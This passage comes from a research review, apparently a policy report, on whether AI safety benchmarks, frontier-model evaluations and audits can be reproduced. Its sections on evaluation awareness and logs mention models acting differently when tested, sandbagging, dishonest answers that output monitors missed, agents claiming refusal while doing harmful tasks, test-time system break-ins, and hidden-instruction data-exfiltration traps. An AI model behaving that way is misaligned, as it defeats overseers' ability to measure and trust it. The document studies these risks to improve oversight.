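Suppose the model in the example gives unsafe answers to 4% of prompts. The first laboratory's scorer catches 75% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, so on average it reports 0.75 × 4% + 0.01 × 96%, or about 4%. The second laboratory's scorer catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 2.5% of safe ones, so on average it reports 6%. The second scorer is better at catching unsafe answers, but the first reports about the right rate because its misses and false alarms happen to cancel out.

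With 200 prompts each, the gap between the laboratories looks like random noise. With 20,000 each, the margins of error shrink to about 0.3 points but the results are still 4% and 6%, so both laboratories would be sure of their figures and still disagree about whether the model may be released.

A laboratory that knows its scorer's error rates can correct for them by subtracting the false alarm rate from the measured rate, then dividing the result by the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. For the second laboratory, this gives (6% − 2.5%) ÷ (90% − 2.5%), or 4%. But estimating a false alarm rate of 2.5% to within one percentage point would require people to check more than 900 safe answers.

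The laboratory would also have to repeat this check for each model, because a scorer can be equally accurate overall on two models and still make different errors on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against two systems, and the scorer is 80% accurate on each. But it reports a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes more false alarms on the second and misses fewer successes. They cite a real case in which two scorers often mistook Claude 2.1's way of responding safely for harmful behavior.

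This correction works only if people agree on what counts as unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts the scorers disagreed on most and found many borderline cases. One was a question about how surveillance cameras can be used to obtain private information. Some scorers penalised any substantial explanation, while others objected only to usable instructions. Each scorer may be applying its own rubric perfectly. More testing won't settle which definition to use, so whoever writes the 5% rule has to choose one.

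Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from the jailbreak comparison. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, and that seven prompts were borderline and two harmless. A high "attack success rate" on these prompts is therefore weak evidence of danger.

### Question format and the software around the model

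Gringras tested much more capable models than Khan and Hadfield-Menell did, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which were among the leading models in February 2026. Gringras preregistered the main study and collected 60,112 scored answers on four benchmarks, which covered bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether models refuse the right requests. The models answered directly and through three kinds of scaffold, which is software that organises a model's work, for example by having a second copy of the model check its answer.

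Two of the scaffolds lowered the average share of safe answers by less than one point. The third lowered it by 7.3 points. This scaffold splits each question into parts, has the model answer them separately and then combines the answers. Most of the benchmarks were multiple choice, and the splitting usually removed the options before the model worked on the parts. On a sample of 200 questions, putting the options back recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for a fifth. Much of the apparent loss of safety therefore came from a change in the test.

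The average also hid opposite effects on different models. On the same sycophancy questions, this scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. So a regulator can't estimate a model's score with the scaffold by subtracting a standard amount from its score on a direct test.

In a smaller experiment, five models answered 220 questions both as multiple choice and in their own words. With free answers, the share of non-sycophantic replies rose from 34% to 53%, and the share of unbiased replies from 94% to 99%. The least sycophantic model changed from GPT-5.2 in multiple choice to Opus 4.6 in free answers. A program checked the multiple-choice answers while a judge model graded the free ones, so some of the difference may come from the scoring. According to Gringras, neither the EU's AI Act nor US guidance on benchmarks requires developers to test both formats.

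Scoring errors could be larger than any of these effects. In an earlier draft, Gringras detected refusals with a program that looked for key words, which would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five secondary findings. Another program, meant to extract the letter of the chosen answer, sometimes picked the word "I" from sentences such as "I can determine that". This bug widened the gap between two commercial scaffolds from 15 points to 48. Repeating the analysis under many statistical assumptions had not exposed the bug, which Gringras found by reading the models' replies.

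Gringras also estimated how well models would keep their relative positions on an overall safety score if someone used other benchmarks and scaffolds. The generalisability coefficient, G, is the share of the variation in models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. At 1 the averages would be perfectly reliable, and at 0 they would be useless for comparing models. Gringras estimated G at 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88.

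Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite this work as finding "near-zero" generalisability, but the October 2026 version does not support that. The calculation used only five models, and the interval covers almost the whole range from worthless to very good. The result gives regulators no reason to trust a single safety score when they decide on a release, but it doesn't prove that such a score could never work. Gringras estimates that using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise G to about 0.5. The work also needs independent replication because Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, although the loss from the third scaffold remained when Gringras left that model out.

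### Benchmarks with the same label

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) supports the concern about scorers with a much larger comparison. The study ran 53 open and closed models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Safety benchmarks presented as measuring the same thing often ranked models very differently. For bias and refusal, some pairs of rankings were unrelated or opposed.

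In the part of the study on scoring, some benchmarks used a judge model to grade answers and the rest used simpler methods. Two benchmarks that both used a judge model tended to produce similar rankings, and sharing this grading method predicted similarity better than claiming to measure the same concept. The results looked much the same for models released before and after October 2024, so they are not specific to one generation of models.

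They also found that one popular bias test, BBQ, may partly measure reasoning ability. It asks questions such as which of two people is strong when the passage doesn't say. A model may pick the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ tracked their results on reasoning tests more closely than those on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, so an improvement could just mean that the model reasons better.

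Disagreement between benchmarks doesn't show which one is at fault, or whether any is. Desai, Truong and colleagues point out that a concept such as bias may have several parts, and two good tests may measure different ones. A regulator would still need to know which part a score measures before writing that score into a rule.

### What benchmark authors leave out

Benchmark papers often lack the information needed to judge a score. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Most defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. On papers read by two reviewers, agreement was 0.52 on a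 scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages for less clear-cut questions are approximate.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity. Under the other 174, a rude joke and instructions for a weapon could count equally towards a 5% limit on failures.

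A pass rate also ignores how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. In their example, one model failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 15.2% of requests for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. Requests for sexual content were also far more common, so the formula gives a difference of about 800 times in real use. Their table has a much smaller difference because it gives the product for sexual content as 0.12% of all conversations, when the correct product is 0.9%.

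### Which regulatory uses survive

Scores are most dependable for separating models at the extremes. A regulator could use several benchmarks to identify models that rarely or never refuse, since those ranked near the bottom under almost any combination of prompts and scorer. It could also track one model over time with the same prompts and scorer, comparing results prompt by prompt to reduce noise. If a new version writes in a different style, people should check that the scorer still grades its answers correctly.

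Rankings of similar models and fine thresholds do not hold up when a benchmark is run differently. The evidence does not support preferring the fifth-safest model to the eighth, or treating 4.9% and 5.1% differently. Yet some planned uses of benchmarks depend on such distinctions. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) expect benchmarks to be fundamental to how the EU decides which general-purpose models pose systemic risks and are therefore subject to extra duties. They are researchers at the European Commission, though they don't speak for it. After reviewing about 100 critical studies, they warn against trusting benchmarks too much and want benchmarks to meet the same transparency standards as the AI systems they test.

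If a regulator must set a limit, the rule should specify the pool of prompts, the number of attempts, the model's settings, the definition of "unsafe", how to check the scorer, and who has the burden of proof. If the developer has to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, its model can give no more than 4 unsafe answers in 200, or about 60 in 1,500. If the regulator has to show with the same confidence that the rate is above 5%, it needs at least 16 unsafe answers in 200. A result from 5 to 15 is not enough to show either, and both laboratories' results, 8 and 12, fall in that range. The sensible response is a larger test, with people reading the answers on which the scorers disagree.

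Specifying every detail of how a benchmark is run would make the result more repeatable, but would also give developers a precise target to train for. A regulator could guard against this by keeping a second set of prompts and a second scorer secret. If a model passes the published test comfortably but fails the secret one, the regulator should find out why before relying on either score.

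## Safety evaluations of frontier models: what is disclosed and what independent testers can check

Most developers of frontier models publish a report with each new model that describes their safety tests, including tests of whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). These reports rarely contain everything another team would need to repeat the tests. Governments and independent organisations also test some frontier models, but they usually depend on the developer for access.

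### What developers publish

Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has tracked how much AI companies disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover how each company built its flagship model, the model itself and how people use it. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, from public documents. Two team members scored each indicator separately, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and settled the remaining cases by discussion. Companies then had a chance to respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

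The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. These totals include matters such as energy use and data workers' pay, so a regulator interested in safety tests should look at the few indicators that cover them:

| What the company tested | Companies that published results | Companies that published enough code and prompts for a reproduction |
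|---|---|---|
| The model's capabilities | 12 of 13 | 2 (AI21 Labs and IBM) |
| Its risks, before release | 4 of 13 | 1 (IBM) |
| How well its safeguards work | 3 of 13 | 0 |

The last column records whether the materials were public, not whether anyone had used them to get the same results. IBM, the only company with a reproducible risk evaluation, is unusual because its Granite models are open. They are also not frontier models, since IBM estimated that one of them cost about $10 million to build. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer.

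The average score was 58 in 2024, but it is not directly comparable with the 2025 average because Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. They also scored a different group of companies, and only seven submitted reports, down from 14. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the fall as a decline in transparency, and some of it is. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The averages can't show how much of the fall is due to changes like this. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists no later edition, so the index does not yet cover models released in 2026.

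### The evidential inversion

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the most consequential claims about AI safety are often the least reproducible. They call this an "evidential inversion", because in most of machine learning researchers expect more openness when more depends on a result. They also distinguish descriptive claims, such as a benchmark score, from normative ones, such as the conclusion that a model is safe enough to release. They rate five types of claim:

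| Type of claim | Consequence | Current reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine learning result, such as accuracy at recognising images | Low to moderate | High |
| Capability benchmark, such as a test of general knowledge | Moderate | Moderate |
| Safety evaluation, such as a pass rate on harmful requests | High | Low |
| Summary of attacks by a red team, such as attempts to get help with biological weapons | Very high | Minimal |
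| Conclusion about risks to society | Governance-defining | Near zero |

These ratings are the authors' own judgments, informed by the transparency index and another index of AI companies. The authors did not sample claims and rate each one, so the table is best read as a hypothesis.

The paper also lists what an outsider would need to check different claims. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, may conclude that a model gives no dangerous help with weapons. To check this, an outsider needs the team's protocol, the threshold for "dangerous" and the reasons for choosing it. In the paper's assessment, developers almost never publish these. If a company claims that a training method cut toxic answers by 80%, an outsider needs the reward model, which graded answers during training, and the software that ran the tests. Companies almost never release these either. To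 check a claim that a model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure, an outsider needs to know who tested it, what the tests covered and how they were scored.

One of the paper's examples, a claim that a model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in the HarmBench benchmark, doesn't fit well. The paper says the prompts are typically withheld, but HarmBench is public. A developer could still prevent a reproduction by withholding the scorer's instructions or the exact model version. The 94% figure is also descriptive by the paper's own definition, and becomes normative only when someone uses it to argue that the model is safe to release.

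In the transparency index, far fewer companies publish results about risks and safeguards than about capabilities. The difference in reproducibility is much smaller, because hardly any company makes even its capability tests reproducible. Two companies do so for capabilities, one for risks and none for safeguards. The evidence that companies say less about the tests that matter most is therefore stronger than the evidence that those tests are much harder to reproduce.

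Companies have several reasons to say less about risks. Publishing the prompts from a weapons test could help an attacker. Wan and colleagues add that good capability scores help sell a product, while reports of risks could expose a company to lawsuits. The danger to the public is a good reason not to publish test materials, but a developer can still show them to a regulator in confidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose tiers of disclosure on this principle, with less weight given to claims that nobody outside the company can check.

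Outsiders may not know there is anything to check. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, a commentary in *Science*, credits the companies for reporting this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, contrasts these incidents with new mathematical results from an OpenAI system, which came with proofs that others could check. Checking a proof doesn't require access to the model that wrote it, but investigators need the developer's records to check an account of an escape from a test environment.

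### Three governments test the same model

Government institutes have tried to find out whether they can get the same results as one another. In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They describe the exercise in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. All three used the same public benchmarks for school mathematics and reading comprehension:

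| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, at first | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Mathematics, after correction | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

For the mathematics test, every institute showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same examples, but Singapore's score was 6.5 points lower. The institutes shared their code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to the limits on answer length and to the programs that extracted the final answer. With these settings aligned, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, which means that the test setup had caused more than 60% of the mistakes in its first result.

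The institutes deliberately tested reading comprehension in different ways. The UK and Singapore gave the model basic instructions. The US institute spent extra time improving its prompts and had the model reason step by step, and its score was 9.4 points higher than the UK's. Neither score is wrong, but the UK's is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the US institute's to what the model can do. For a dangerous capability, a regulator needs the higher figure, because a determined attacker will also improve their prompts.

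This was an easy case for reproduction. The model was open, the benchmarks were public, and the teams met every week to compare findings. None of the benchmarks measured safety, since the aim was to learn about testing methods. A regulator examining a closed model with secret tests might not notice a disagreement between results, and would have more trouble finding its cause.

### What the later exercises held fixed

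The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has published two more joint exercises. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, in February 2025. It examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which can use tools such as email and file systems. The US did not take part, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

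*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise. For the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the institutes assembled 158 tasks and translated them from English into eight other languages. Some tasks were openly harmful requests. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing hidden instructions to send the user's private data to a stranger. A third group were vague or risky in ways the user had not noticed, such as a request to email a person whose name matched several contacts.

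The institutes standardized much more of the testing than in 2024. They used the same tasks, models, agent software and pass/fail criteria for every language. Singapore ran the main tests for everyone, while France and South Korea also ran their own variations. Some of the original benchmarks used a language model to imitate the agent's tools, so the tools could respond differently each time. The institutes wrote fixed versions by hand, which made the test more repeatable, but simulating the tools also made it less realistic.

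Because Singapore ran the main tests, the exercise could show how results vary with language but not whether nine institutes working separately would agree. The 2024 pilot is still better evidence on that question. The third exercise was also hard for outsiders to reproduce, because the description of the fraud and leakage tests gives only a letter for each model, its rough size and whether it was open.

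A low pass rate could mean that an agent was dangerous, too cautious or incompetent, and a regulator would respond differently in each case. An agent failed a harmless task if it refused outright, and on the vague tasks it could also fail because it couldn't use the tools properly.

Two language models judged every attempt, and people fluent in each language then gave their own verdicts. The institutes used the rate of disagreement to measure how reliable the judge models were. But the human annotators could see the models' verdicts, which may have influenced them to agree and made the judges look more accurate than they were. The comparison across languages was useful because one judge model officially supported only English, but annotators who couldn't see the models' verdicts would have provided a stronger test.

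### Why testers need the logs

The Singapore institute needed the logs, which record what the model received and produced at each step, to find the problem, because its score could not have revealed it. Logs matter even more for agents, whose final message may misrepresent what they did. Seah and colleagues asked annotators to look for several inconsistencies, including an agent carrying out a harmful task while stating that it had refused.

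Suppose a developer reports that its model failed all 20 attempts to break into a simulated company network. This would be reassuring if the logs showed that the model tried sensible attacks and could not make them work. But the logs might instead show that the model refused to try, that it reached its output length limit, or that the simulated network crashed, in which case the 20 failures are little evidence about what the model could do for a skilled attacker. Such problems do occur, and the cybersecurity part of the third joint exercise included a separate analysis of bugs in the virtual machines.

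Successes need checking too, because a model may find the answer in a file that the testers forgot to remove, or satisfy the scoring program without completing the task. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what biologists learn to ask of any experiment, which is what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. A total score is seldom enough to tell what a test of an agent measured.

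Developers sometimes publish selected examples from their logs. These help readers understand the test, but a developer can choose examples that favour its interpretation. A regulator needs the complete logs, or a random sample that it draws itself, although even complete logs cover only what the testers tried. The regulator would usually have to keep the logs confidential, because a log of a successful attack may contain enough detail for someone to repeat it.

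### Testing with the developer's permission

Anyone can download an open model and test it, but testing a closed one before release requires the developer's cooperation. METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do on their own, marks on its website which evaluations it did in partnership with a developer. Of its six most recent model reports, from April 2025 to September 2026, five were done in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The sixth covered open models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

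The US government has a similar arrangement through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, which has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A critic in Tech Policy Press's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* accepts that CAISI's security evaluations may be rigorous, but argues that they are not independent of industry influence and cover too few of the public's concerns, which include privacy. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that CAISI, METR and other outside evaluators lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

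These complaints need different remedies. Longer access would let CAISI run more tests, but would leave it just as dependent on the companies. A legal right to access would reduce that dependence, but other researchers still couldn't check CAISI's results unless it shared its methods with them.

Governments can also keep their own evidence secret. In June 2026, citing national security, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 model days after release. Anthropic disputed that the technique the government had flagged was dangerous. According to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), the company said that rival models could do the same and that the government had shown almost none of its evidence.

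The government may have been right and may have had good reason not to publish a dangerous technique. But without the evidence, nobody could rerun its test or compare the model with its rivals under the same conditions. An independent team with security clearance could have done both and published only its conclusion. A regulator will have a weak case for expecting checkable evidence from developers if its own decisions rest on evidence that even the affected company can't examine.

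### What outsiders could check about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how much remains inaccessible to outsiders even when a developer is fairly open. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose it as an example because they consider it the most cooperative disclosure to date. Anthropic published a technical report on the model and an updated risk assessment. The UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security published their own evaluations. Anthropic also promises in its policy to keep redactions in its public risk reports to a minimum and to give outside reviewers a private version.

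Outsiders could read much of Anthropic's reasoning and compare its account of the model's hacking abilities with the UK institute's. But Anthropic redacted key sections of the risk report, and its capability tests relied heavily on internal methods. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that third parties still could not reproduce the claims that mattered for safety. They don't go through those claims one by one, so readers can't tell from their account exactly which ones couldn't be checked or how much each redaction mattered.

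An independent evaluation is usually closer to a replication than to a reproduction, and replication works well for confirming alarming claims. If the developer and a government institute separately find that a model can break into computer networks, a regulator can be fairly sure they are right, even if neither publishes its methods.

Claims that a model lacks dangerous behaviour are harder to confirm, because if both teams fail to elicit it, they may both have used weak prompts or too few attempts. A regulator needs to know how hard each team tried, but internal methods and redactions hide that information. Both outside evaluations of Mythos Preview covered only cybersecurity, so they did not test Anthropic's conclusions about other dangers, such as biological weapons.

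### Few attempts and changing models

Many frontier tests involve long tasks. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, prompting them as a user would. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, argue that many existing methods are poorly suited to agents that act over time and pursue open-ended goals. One difficulty is that a laboratory can put thousands of short questions to a model in an afternoon, but may manage only a handful of attempts at a task if each takes an agent many hours.

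Ten failures in a row are weak evidence that an agent can't do something. An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of failing ten independent attempts. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 5%, a tester would need 59 failures in a row. Even then, an attacker who can try hundreds of times might still succeed.

Testers can learn more from a few long attempts by recording partial progress. If an agent completes nine of the ten steps in a simulated attack, a regulator should be much more worried than if it fails at the first, although pass/fail scoring counts both as failures. Testers should preregister the steps. But an agent may take a route that nobody expected, so someone still has to read the logs.

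Differences in elicitation make it hard to compare results between teams. Changing the prompts alone moved the reading score in the 2024 pilot by almost ten points, and an agent's results also depend on its tools, its time limit and how often it can start again. An outside team's score may be lower than the developer's because the team ran a weaker test, or higher because the developer underestimated its model. Readers can't tell whether either happened if the report omits these details.

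The model may also change between tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that a developer might evaluate a checkpoint from partway through training, a release candidate, a version with weakened refusals or the finished product. Testing a version with weakened refusals is a good way to measure what the model can do, because it declines fewer tasks, but it doesn't show whether the product's safeguards work. When the finished product is tested, a very capable model may score low because of its safeguards, and someone may later find a way around them.

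Outsiders can't always tell which version of a model they are using. In the 2025 transparency index, six of the 13 companies had no published procedure for numbering and retiring versions of their models. After a company withdraws a closed model, nobody outside the company can repeat tests on it. Companies also release new versions quickly. METR published reports on GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. If a replication takes a year, the model it tests may well have few users left by the time it is finished.

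### When a model recognises the test

Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that evaluation awareness could undermine test results. A model that can both deceive people and recognise a test might appear harmless until it is released. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by Vishwarupe and colleagues, concluded that reliable safety testing before release had become harder and that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

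A simple example shows why repetition does not solve this problem. Suppose a model behaves unsafely in 1% of the conversations it takes for tests and in 10% of those it takes for real. It recognises 95% of test conversations and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests. The expected rates of unsafe behaviour are

- in the test, 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%
- in real use, 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.55%

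With a million test conversations, the laboratory would measure the 1.45% rate very precisely, and a second team using equally artificial prompts would get the same figure. The result would be repeatable, reproducible and replicable, but it would still understate the rate in real use by a factor of more than six.

A model can behave differently in tests without any hidden plan. For instance, test prompts may resemble examples from its safety training, so it responds to them more carefully. A model may also behave worse in a test if it treats the scenario as fiction and does things it would never do for a real user. Evidence that a model has recognised a test is therefore a reason to doubt the result, but does not alone show whether the model is safer or more dangerous than its score indicates.

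Testers can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by giving it pairs of tasks that differ only in how realistic they seem. A large difference in behaviour would be a warning sign, but a small one is less informative because the model may have recognised both versions as tests. Testers can also compare test results with conversations from real use, but they need the developer's data for that, and by then people are already using the model.

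Another approach is to read the model's reasoning, the working notes that many models write before they answer. According to IAPS, much of what researchers know about sandbagging, deliberate underperformance by a model, comes from these notes. IAPS warns that competition may push developers towards designs without readable reasoning. The notes may also omit what influenced the model's answer, so a model may know it is being tested even if its notes don't mention a test.

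Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. As an outside evaluator, it stands to benefit, but the argument is sound. A tester who sees only a model's answers can't tell whether it is behaving well only because it has recognised a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite an experiment in which frontier models gave dishonest answers that none of the monitors relying only on output detected.

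### Whether companies act on outside findings

A sound outside evaluation may still change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. Its lead author, Stephen Casper, also led the earlier critique of evidence-based AI policy. The researchers extracted 1,120 findings about frontier models and classified 211 as adverse findings about possible safety hazards traceable to a particular model or developer. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

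For 154 of the 179 (86%), the study found no specific and proportionate response from the company on the public record. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a new safeguard or an access restriction, that the company explicitly linked to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure may include findings that companies acted on, because a company that quietly fixed a problem, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Some findings may also have been mistaken, or have concerned a version that the company had already replaced. There is good evidence for the study's narrower conclusion that the public can seldom tell whether a company has dealt with a risk that outsiders found. A regulator could find out by repeating the original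 test on the updated model, if the evaluator had kept the prompts, code and logs.

Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, although people still question the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make sure that companies' promises of access produce useful results. Access did not guarantee consistent results in the 2024 pilot. All three governments could download the whole of Llama 3.1, but their scores on school mathematics still differed by more than six points until they compared their code and logs.

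## Audits of deployed systems: would a second auditor find the same?

An audit of a deployed system examines a product that its developer keeps changing and that includes more than the model, whereas a benchmark run tests one checkpoint under fixed settings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists parts of the product that can change while the checkpoint stays the same, including the company's hidden instructions to the model, the filters on its input and output, the tools it can use, and the rules that send some requests to a different model. The paper calls this "configuration drift". Personalisation can also give two users different answers on the same day. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different results without either making a mistake. The company could also mislead both of them, because it usually controls what they see.

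### The same model through two interfaces

Most outside testers reach a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets a program send it prompts, while most of the public uses a chat website or app. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared API and website responses from one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant, in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*. They took 198 questions from the bias test BBQ and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. They put each question to the API and to the ChatGPT website, with and without web search, three times per setup, and collected all 4,812 responses within a week. They counted a question as inconsistent if the three runs did not all give the same answer.

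| Test | Web search | Accuracy, API | Accuracy, website | Inconsistent questions, API | Inconsistent questions, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | off | 81.9% | 79.1% | 13.1% | 14.7% |
| BBQ | on | 77.8% | 75.9% | 19.2% | 21.2% |
| SafetyBench | off | 88.5% | 85.9% | 6.4% | 12.3% |
| SafetyBench | on | 80.6% | 84.4% | 12.8% | 8.4% |

Search lowered accuracy in every case. On SafetyBench, accuracy fell by almost eight points on the API but only 1.5 on the website, so the website scored lower than the API without search and higher with it. An auditor who tested the API without search would have reported 88.5%, about three to four points higher than the accuracy visitors to the website got. On BBQ, the differences between the API and the website could be due to chance.

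Some disagreement between the API and the website comes from the model's randomness. To separate this from the effect of the interface, the researchers compared pairs of answers to the same question. On BBQ without search, two API answers differed 8.9% of the time, two website answers 10.0%, and mixed pairs (one of each) 13.0%. Mixed pairs disagreed most in all four comparisons. Much, but not all, of the disagreement would have appeared if an auditor had rerun the test on one interface.

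The API and the website also cited mostly different sources. When search was on, only 4% of the web pages cited for a question appeared in both answers. An audit of whether a chatbot sends people to reliable medical sources would therefore have to test the chatbot through its website.

Encarnación and colleagues also found that the model refused some questions in one run and answered them in another, and concluded that a safeguard is useless if users can get past it by asking again. But they saw only six refusals, all on multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, which is weak evidence of how the model handles dangerous requests. They tested one model in one week, without logging in, and did not try to identify which part of the product caused the differences. Other products may show larger or smaller gaps. Still, an audit report that omits the interface, the search setting and the date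 leaves out details a second auditor would need to match.

### What each kind of access lets a second auditor repeat

An auditor with black-box access can only send prompts and read the answers. White-box access includes the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers set during training). *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) traces the case for deeper access partly to Casper and other researchers, who argued in 2024 that black-box queries can miss information an auditor needs to test a developer's claims. Auditors can also use company records, which help with different questions from the other two sources of evidence.

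| What the auditor can use | What a second auditor could repeat | What both could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The same prompts, if the product has not changed | Whether good behaviour comes from the model or from a filter around it |
| The model's internals | Tests on the same saved version, with and without its safeguards | Whether customers use that version, and what other systems the company runs |
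| Company records, such as test logs, release decisions and incident reports | The developer's own tests, and checks on whether staff followed its rules | Records that the company withheld or altered |

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four levels of assurance, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the first level, an auditor typically spends a few weeks testing one system through an API, with access to several versions and a little internal information. The auditor still relies heavily on what the company says. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that such an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000.

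A second-level audit takes months and might cost $1 million or more. Auditors see some of the model's internals, read safety documents and test logs, and interview staff. They reproduce a sample of the developer's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This could reveal that a developer published only its best results, which auditors could not find out just by querying the model.

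At the third level, auditors have full access to the company's models and monitor it for years. The fourth is meant to catch deception by a determined company, and it depends on technology that does not exist yet. Either level could cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second for the most advanced. Some of these researchers work for organisations that test AI models and would gain from more demand for audits. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025.

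Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to state the model version and settings it depends on, and to expire when these change significantly. That would help a second auditor tell an error in the first audit from a change in the product. But they acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count as significant.

Deeper access can also produce reports that look better supported than they are. Yoo had a small language model act as an auditor and report on 60 passages from AI policy documents, citing evidence for each finding. Yoo kept the passages and instructions the same but gave the auditor either highlights from the passage, data on another model's internal workings as it processed the passage, or both. In a control, the auditor got internal data for a different passage. Human reviewers then scored the reports.

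Internal data raised the average number of citations per report from 3.9 to 10.1. But the reviewers rated these reports as less closely tied to the passage, at 3.25 out of 5 compared with 4.52 for reports based on highlights. When the internal data came from the wrong passage, the auditor still averaged 9.7 citations per report. In 39 of those 60 reports, the auditor was largely right about the policy but relied heavily on irrelevant evidence. Only three of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak.

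In this experiment, the passage alone contained the answers, so internal data had little to add. Human auditors might also use that data better. Reports based on both kinds of evidence were slightly more useful than those based on highlights alone (4.92 versus 4.68). The control, which replaces the internal data with data from an unrelated case, is worth copying in real audits. If the auditor still reaches the same conclusion, the original data was not supporting it.

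### Recreating a decision from six months ago

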